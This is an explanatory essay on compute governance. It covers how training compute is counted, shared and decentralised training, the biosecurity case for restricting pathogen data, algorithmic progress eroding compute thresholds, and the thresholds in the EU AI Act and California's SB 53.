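# Computing power as a control on AI capability, and the enforcement of limits on shared computing

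## What are compute governance and shared computing?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to make and run artificial intelligence (AI). Compute governance means influencing how people develop and use AI through access to compute, knowledge of it or limits on it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues include aims as different as limiting misuse, supporting a country's own industry and competing with rival states. A government can therefore practise compute governance by buying chips for its universities or by banning chip exports.

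Shared computing means running work on machines that belong to others, or on a pool of machines. The machines may be rented, connected by cable, or lent by volunteers. Sharing matters to compute governance because a rule about computing power has to apply to particular people in particular places. Sharing can separate the owner of a machine from the person who decides what runs on it. It can also spread one job over so many places that the job can't be detected from any single building.

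### From data to a working model

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to such a model: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text and images. Algorithms are the design of the model and the method for adjusting its numbers, and compute is the computing power used to run them. Skilled people have to supply and combine all three inputs. A better algorithm can get the same result with less compute.

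Training sets the weights. For a language model, the program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict the next token, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to produce an answer without changing them.

One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues therefore say that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference, and cite an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud business. The balance is different at a company racing to build its next model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the developer Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget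 on research and training.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or to specialise it in law. It usually needs much less compute than the original training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties under European Union law only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less than that.

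A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable machines can run or retrain it. Open source is a stricter term. To qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions, a developer must also publish the model's architecture and information on its use, and release the model under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute it. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model starts with a model that is already trained, so a limit on large training runs does not restrict them.

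### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Nobody has to count the operations one by one, because a short formula gives the total for a training run quite well:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To make a prediction for one token, the program uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. It then works backward from the error to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, 4N, because at each layer the program both passes the error back to the previous layer and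 computes the correction to the layer's own parameters. The two passes add up to 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP ranks with the most advanced, and extra safety duties follow. The example model is below the threshold, but training it on about 24 trillion tokens would put it above.

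*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, checked the formula's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count that allows for the length of the training texts. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the active parameters. The formula would also become less accurate if developers trained mainly on very long texts, because it leaves out the part of the computation that grows with text length.

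FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, and FLOP per second is the rate at which chips perform them. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people often write the rate as "FLOPS". Erben and colleagues connect them in a second formula, in which training compute equals the number of chips, times the peak rate of each chip, times the duration of the run, times the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. That share is typically between 20% and 60%.

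The rate is usually compared with that of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can do close to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak speed, the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example would take about 500 years on one H100, three months on 2,000, and eleven days on 16,384, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A threshold on total computation treats these three runs alike because their totals are the same, but a rule about the size of a cluster (a group of chips that work as one system) would not.

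Chips differ in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this figure as a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications on paper.

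Published speeds for the same chip can differ, which leaves room for error. Epoch AI lists the H100's 8-bit rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion. The larger figure assumes a mode in which half of the model's numbers are zero and the chip skips them. A rule based on chip speed has to specify which figure it uses.

### Why training normally happens in one building

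The thousands of chips in a large training run cannot work separately for long. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the data. Each group then produces a proposed change to every weight, and the groups must combine these changes before any of them can continue. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that these exchanges happen several times a second. Mark Russinovich, a technical chief at Microsoft, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow link delays the whole job, because all the other chips sit idle until the last results arrive.

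The messages are also huge, because each one lists a change for every weight in the model. Inside a server, the links between H100s carry up to 900 gigabytes per second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, roughly a hundred thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the effect on ordinary training. For a model with 671 billion parameters, as in the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, sending and receiving one update at home speed would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 updates, so it would take around 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter example would need most of a day for each update.

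For a long time, this was a decisive reason to put the chips side by side. Low-communication training, a family of methods that let machines exchange updates rarely and in compressed form, has since weakened it.

### Three kinds of shared computing

The most common kind of shared computing is the rented cloud machine. A cloud company owns the data centre, and a customer pays to use some of its chips for an hour or for years. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent their compute from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that other companies owned nearly all of them.

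A second kind joins several sites that have one owner. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked a data centre in Wisconsin to another roughly 700 miles away in Atlanta, using dedicated fibre-optic cable, and plans to add more. Microsoft's reason for building so far apart, despite the trouble distance causes, is that no single place offers enough land and electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the largest training runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and cites projections of five gigawatts or more by 2030. It defines *distributed training* as training one model across distant sites under central direction, and lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way.

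Machines can also come from many independent owners. The best-known example is Folding@home, which began in 2000 and simulates how proteins fold into shape, a process that goes wrong in many diseases. Volunteers install a program, and a central server sends it small pieces of the simulation to work on when their computers would otherwise be idle. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million, according to *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021). At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which Epoch AI says was more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined.

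Folding@home could grow like that because its work is divided into pieces that do not depend on each other. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, the project's own account, describes "work units" that each computer can finish without communicating with the others. A slow laptop delays only its own unit, whereas in AI training it would delay every other computer. A million volunteers' computers therefore could not necessarily be combined to train a model.

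People have nevertheless trained models this way. The start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1 over the internet, on machines from many contributors. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of the 70-billion-parameter example. *Decentralised training* means training one model on the machines of many independent owners, and each machine or site that takes part is a node. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" more strictly, for training with no central coordinator. That would require a peer-to-peer network, whose members supply resources to each other directly, without a central server. By their account, no training project had fully achieved this by mid-2025.

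The kinds also mix in practice. Microsoft's linked sites do work for OpenAI, which makes them rented machines and one owner's network at once.

### What governments do with compute

Because chips are physical, officials can find, count and withhold them. Governments have begun to use this ability to see what AI developers are doing, influence who gets to build what, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues call these uses visibility, allocation and enforcement.

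Visibility mostly means reporting. A developer whose model reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or who learns that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cloud companies could also provide information. Heim and colleagues point out that an operator knows which chips a customer uses, how many and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. This is often enough to tell training from inference without looking at the customer's data, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant traffic, while a training cluster can keep its data on site.

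Governments can allocate computing power by providing it or by restricting access to it. The United States and the United Kingdom fund national pools of AI compute for researchers who could not afford their own. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

Enforcement through compute is the least developed of the three. One proposal is a chip that can form fast connections with only a small number of others, so that a buyer could run modest jobs on it but not assemble thousands into a training cluster. No such chip existed when Heim and colleagues described the idea. Another proposal would use cryptography to divide control over starting a very large training run among several parties, much as some nuclear weapons can't be armed without a code from a separate authority.

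Officials need someone to whom they can apply each of these measures. A cloud company can answer questions about its customers, and the owner of linked sites can be held responsible for all of them. Pools of independent machines have so far had someone in charge too. Folding@home has a central server, and Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-1. But Prime Intellect has said it wants to eliminate central control of training, and in a network without it, officials would have only the owners of the individual machines to deal with.

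## Why might compute be easier to control than data?

The chips for a large training run fill a building, whereas a dataset can fit on a hard drive. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a small number of companies supply it. They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

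| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can an outsider find it? | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability: can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can an outsider measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration: do only a few suppliers exist? | High | Low | Medium | High |

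These ratings are judgements. The compute column refers to large numbers of data-centre chips, and a single gaming computer would score much lower on most rows.

### How chips compare on each property

Larger computing clusters are easier to detect. One server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. The building may cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a connection to the grid. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

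A dataset has no comparable signs to give it away. At about four characters per token, the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier training example amount to about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The finished 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, and an algorithm may fill only a few pages of a published paper. But anyone who wants to train a large model with these things also needs the chips, which are hard to hide.

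A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing, though. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so an inspector would still need the owner's records. Some owners might build underground or inside another industrial site. Smaller clusters also stand out less. The 2,000 H100s that could train the example model in three months would draw only about 2.5 megawatts.

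Excludability is the power to keep others from using something. Whoever holds an AI chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, so a hacker may get in for a while, but the holder can end that access. The holder of a secret dataset has a similar power until somebody publishes or steals it. A developer can likewise keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell only the answers, which is why Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of both data and models "medium". Algorithms are less excludable. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

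Control over compute belongs to whoever holds the chips, usually a company. A government can exercise that control only through laws that the company obeys, and it loses control of chips smuggled across the border.

Compute is also easy to measure, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Data can be counted in tokens or bytes, but there is no agreed unit for how useful a dataset is. A biological model might learn more about a virus from a few thousand laboratory measurements than from a billion words of web text, yet a limit on tokens would restrict the web text. Talent is even harder to measure. Sastry and colleagues point out that citation counts favour older researchers, and that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control people's work.

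Chips also come from very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor can't appear quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over two or three of these firms can affect the supply of AI chips worldwide. Data is harder to control this way because everyone who writes on the internet supplies it.

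The supply of trained models is concentrated because only tens of organisations work at the frontier. But if even one of them publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can supply that model.

Concentration is probably the least permanent of the four properties. Sastry and colleagues accept that cutting China off from American chips gives it more reason to build its own supply chain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a Chinese supply chain as inevitable, and concludes that compute governance will then stop working as a tool of foreign policy. The American government would lose its influence, but the Chinese government could regulate the new supply chain because it would also consist of factories and machines.

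### The copy problem

These ratings reflect a difference in what economists call rivalry. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so while one person uses that capacity, nobody else can. A dataset is non-rival because a thousand people can train on it at once. Each new copy costs almost nothing, and the copies remain even if the original owner takes the dataset off the internet. Sastry and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier work, call this the "copy problem".

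A leak does more damage to a control on data than to a control on chips, because data can be copied. If smugglers get hold of 5% of the chips under an export ban, they have 5% of the computing power, and the ban still mostly works. If one person in twenty leaks a restricted dataset, everybody can have all of it. A control on chips can therefore work despite some failures, but a control on data has to hold almost every time. Copyright, contracts and criminal law discourage copying, but they are harder to enforce across national borders and have less effect on people willing to break the law.

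Data is also hard to control because people can use a model to generate a substitute, called synthetic data. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists the growing ease of doing this, along with the ease of copying data, among the properties that make data hard to govern. A developer who can't get a collection of expert answers may be able to put the same questions to a strong model and train on its replies.

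Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that this may also weaken controls on compute. A plausible reason is that a developer who trains on a strong model's answers gets some benefit from the compute that went into that model without repeating the computation.

How well synthetic data can replace measured data depends on the subject. Software can already predict a protein's shape from its genetic sequence, so a ban on sharing measured shapes would achieve little while the sequences were available. But unless a model has already learned enough biology to reliably predict how a new variant of a virus behaves in animals, someone has to do the experiment.

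### When data is the scarce ingredient

Open Future (2025), a European think tank, observes that data is abundant and scarce at the same time. Most generative models started with data from the open web, which anyone can collect, so developers look for an advantage in private data that their rivals can't get. The owners of such data already control access to it. Drug companies, for example, keep their laboratory results private for commercial reasons. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) notes that some databases of patient records and infectious-disease sequences require users to sign an agreement, which lets the database's owner cut off and sue anyone who breaks it.

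Some researchers go further and argue that data is the better target for regulation. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it outdated to think that the largest and most compute-intensive models drive risk. It presents data as a more durable focus, partly because laws on sensitive data already exist and could apply to AI. This objection has some force, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. But data can still be copied, and a durable focus is of limited use if the regulator can't find the data.

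Hausenloy and colleagues propose dealing with this by regulating the organisations that handle data. Developers and data vendors would report on their datasets, and vendors would check who their customers are, as banks do. They also want better security for valuable datasets, and filters to remove malicious material. Data producers could add canary tokens, which are distinctive strings hidden in the text. If a model later reproduces the string, the producer has evidence that somebody trained on the data without permission. But a canary token can't reverse a leak, and a thief who finds the string can delete it.

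The strongest case for restricting data comes from biology. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that computing power and code are now widely available, while biological data takes money and expertise to produce. This is almost the opposite of Sastry and colleagues' premise. A specialised model of viruses needs far less compute than a chatbot, so the laboratory results could well be harder to get than the compute.

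They also have some evidence that the data matters. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, performed poorly on human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. When some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This last result also shows why they want to restrict access to the data, since even if a developer leaves it out, someone else who has it can train the model on it.

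Their proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
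| 2 | How viruses able to cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or evade detection | Accredited users only |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

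The secure environment matters most for preventing copying. Bloomfield and colleagues call it a trusted research environment. Researchers send their code to the data, the program runs on guarded machines, and only checked results leave. English researchers already study health records this way, through a system called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the operator would also prevent researchers from taking away the weights of a model trained on it. Access to the data then becomes about as easy to restrict as access to the computer that holds it. But the operator needs enough secure compute to train AI models, which is expensive, and existing environments haven't hosted large training runs.

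The scheme covers only new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Other countries with major laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because data published in one country is available in the others.

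More than 100 researchers have endorsed governing certain biological data the way hospitals handle health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and refining the restrictions through regular reviews. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, applies similar tiers to software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which matches checks on who may use each tool to the tool's risk level.

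Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the research organisation RAND also recommended protecting hazardous datasets. RAND's Steph Guerra, who led the work, worries mainly about open data from universities and research institutes, since companies already guard theirs. Guerra would fund large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, and reserve the datasets that are easiest to misuse for legitimate scientists.

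It is less clear that anyone can separate dangerous data from useful data. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that experts can't identify in advance which data points would enable a dangerous prediction. A model that learns what makes a virus harmless, for use in a vaccine, learns from much the same data as one that predicts what makes a virus harmful. If the report is right, the main option is to leave out large amounts of data, which would hurt useful research.

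In setting their levels, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but they concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If sequences turn out to be enough, the levels would need revision, and much of the hazardous data would already be public.

Data access controls could also slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but before then even the sequence of a new human virus would be at level 1 or higher.

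### A compute threshold that depends on the data

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 based its reporting requirement on both the amount of compute and the type of data used in training. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

The lower line exists because a specialised model can become very good at one task with little compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. At the 2024 cloud price they used, $5.60 per H100 per hour, and with chips running at 30% of peak speed, 10²³ operations would cost about half a million dollars, while reaching the general line would cost about half a billion. A university department could afford the first amount but hardly the second.

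The lower threshold was still rough, since AlphaFold 2 itself would have been below it. The rule also depended on the type of training data, which is much harder to check than the number of operations. A cloud company's usage records don't show whether a customer is training on genetic sequences or on English text, so the company would have to look at the data or ask. The order therefore kept the precision of a compute threshold only for developers who described their data honestly.

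Another part of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required officials to write guidelines for security reviews of government data that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Federal agencies then had to review all the datasets in their inventories and address the most serious risks, including the use of the data to train AI. According to the order, a dataset may be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others, so a reviewer who looks at one file at a time can miss the risk. When President Trump revoked the order, the mandate for these reviews ended along with the reporting thresholds.

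### What its supporters admit

Sastry and colleagues describe compute governance as often "a blunt tool". It acts on chips long before anyone has used them for good or harm, and the same chips can run a weapons project or a cancer study. US officials can't see what a buyer will do with a chip after the sale, so export controls restrict whole countries and organisations, which also hinders harmless research. The controls can also make scientists from those countries think they are the target. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve controls on compute for harms so large that no fine or lawsuit could make up for them.

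Harmless users may also lose some privacy. A cloud company's reports on its customers could expose trade secrets or personal information, and a leak could help business competitors or rival states. The cost to the economy could grow over time, because a threshold that covers a handful of companies today will cover many more if ordinary projects grow past it.

Sastry and colleagues' main remedy is to exempt small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule confined to them would not affect most people's computers. They admit that this boundary may not last, because someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming chips, though they judged massively decentralised training infeasible at the time. If it became practical, regulators would have to choose between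 leaving a gap in the rules and extending them to machines in people's homes.

The most serious drawback of controlling compute is that it concentrates power. An authority that decides who gets large amounts of compute controls something that much of the economy needs, and a large company might persuade it to shut out smaller rivals. A government could use the same authority to suppress dissent. If chips had remote shut-off switches, a hacker who gained control of the switches could disable the machines of everyone who used those chips.

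Dividing the authority among several parties helps only partly. Requiring every party to approve a large training run prevents any one of them from starting a dangerous project alone, but it also lets any one of them block a useful project. Sastry and colleagues therefore call for limits on what regulators may demand, court review, public reports, and a reassessment of every threshold at least once a year.

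## How closely does compute determine what an AI can do?

A limit on compute is useful only if it also limits what developers can build. More compute has reliably produced better models, but the same amount now produces a far better model than it did a few years ago. A fixed legal limit on compute therefore allows more capable models each year.

### Scaling laws

During training, a developer tracks the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided the developer enlarges the model and the data in suitable proportion:

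L ∝ 1 / C^0.05

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Using ten times as much compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, which lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Researchers call a regularity like this a scaling law. The returns are poor but predictable enough that companies have been willing to pay for them. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described how it forecast the finished model's loss from test runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

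A small drop in average loss can reflect a large improvement in ability, though, because most tokens are easy to predict and the improvement may be concentrated in the hard ones, such as the next step of a proof. Nobody can tell from the loss curve which tasks a model will master at a given size. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's success on some programming problems but found other abilities hard to predict. A regulator who sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore guessing what models trained with that much compute will be able to do.

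### Better algorithms

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) showed that dividing the same compute differently between parameters and data can produce a more capable model. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

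Many such improvements add up. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which means it fell by nearly two-thirds each year. Their range for the halving time was wide, from five to fourteen months.

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year. After t years it is 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ, which reaches 10²⁴ when 3ᵗ = 100, or after about 4.2 years. The result is sensitive to the rate:

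| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 1.4 | 2.8 |

At Sastry and colleagues' 2024 cloud price, reducing the compute needed from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations would cut the cost from half a billion dollars to about $5 million. A modest company could then afford the same ability in about four years, even if chips got no cheaper. The compute needed would also have fallen to the 10²⁴ threshold in one proposed treaty.

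The threefold rate may overstate the gains for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress came from methods that save a larger share of compute as models get bigger. Someone training a small model would gain much less than average from these methods.

For the largest developers, however, the rate is probably out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of loss over time. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the graph shows "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. Companies were also using more compute, so the graph doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from algorithms.

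Legislators who set a compute threshold face a dilemma as the compute needed for a given ability falls. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, points out that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies, including start-ups. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt them, small models with abilities that were recently at the frontier go unregulated. The essay notes that GPT-4 launched with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and that 18 months later models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks. Benchmarks probably exaggerate how far small models have caught up, because a small model can do well on a standard test and still have much less knowledge.

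### Three ways around the training count

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1 models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, so a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute. A threshold on training compute doesn't count this work. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models, but according to the 2024 essay, it would not have covered either of the first two o1 models.

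Models like o1 learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, has it attempt each one many times, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, so the reported total depends on whether the developer counts them. If a model produces ten attempts of equal length and learns from only one, producing the attempts takes 20N operations for each token it learns from, and the learning takes 6N. A developer who counts both reports 26N, over four times as much as one who counts only the learning.

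Training on a stronger model's answers, or distillation, is another shortcut. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained one with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its much bigger R1 model. The first copy solved 47% of a set of hard competition math problems, and the second solved 72.6%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead, because someone has to train the stronger model first, but a compute threshold is supposed to apply to followers too.

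### The thresholds in law

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them with fines since August 2026 |
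| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a summary report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations | The same, with fuller reports and a published safety framework | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

A developer whose model is above the EU's compute threshold can argue that the model poses no unusual risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. The Act's recitals count compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as for the main training run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by moving work to a later stage.

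SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold. Companies must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. The California Legislature's text of the law makes the Attorney General responsible for seeking civil penalties. Developers who reach only the compute threshold have lighter duties, according to a legislative bill analysis.

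California's threshold is harder to change. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators won over opponents by raising the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. From 2027 the Department of Technology will advise the Legislature on the law's scope, but only the Legislature can change the threshold.

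GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can build on. If a capable model falls below the threshold, the state loses some of that evidence. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Rules and proposals on rented compute set their own thresholds.

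### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish credited algorithms with much of the recent gain and added that compute still matters greatly for research.

If the figure is right, much of what Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026 was below California's threshold. Anthropic may still have duties under SB 53, because one larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer. But the law requires no report at release for a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

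McCandlish gave no total for any single model and did not explain the counting method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical Claude model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a tenth of that, or whether the figure includes discarded attempts from reinforcement learning. A fourfold difference, as in the example of the ten attempts, could determine which side of the line a model falls on. Anthropic also has an interest in the figure, which supports the lower threshold in its own draft of a federal bill.

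Compute can matter a great deal even when a single training run needs less of it, partly because developers also use it for research. They find better algorithms by running experiments, and they increasingly use AI models to do the research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. A company could therefore use an enormous amount of compute in a year but release only models that each took a modest training run. A regulator could then judge the company's abilities better from its total compute than from the size of any one run.

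McCandlish also cited a Californian review, most likely the report that the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November 2026, after Newsom convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these headline proposals concerns the 10²⁶ line, though standards for all AI companies would make it less important.

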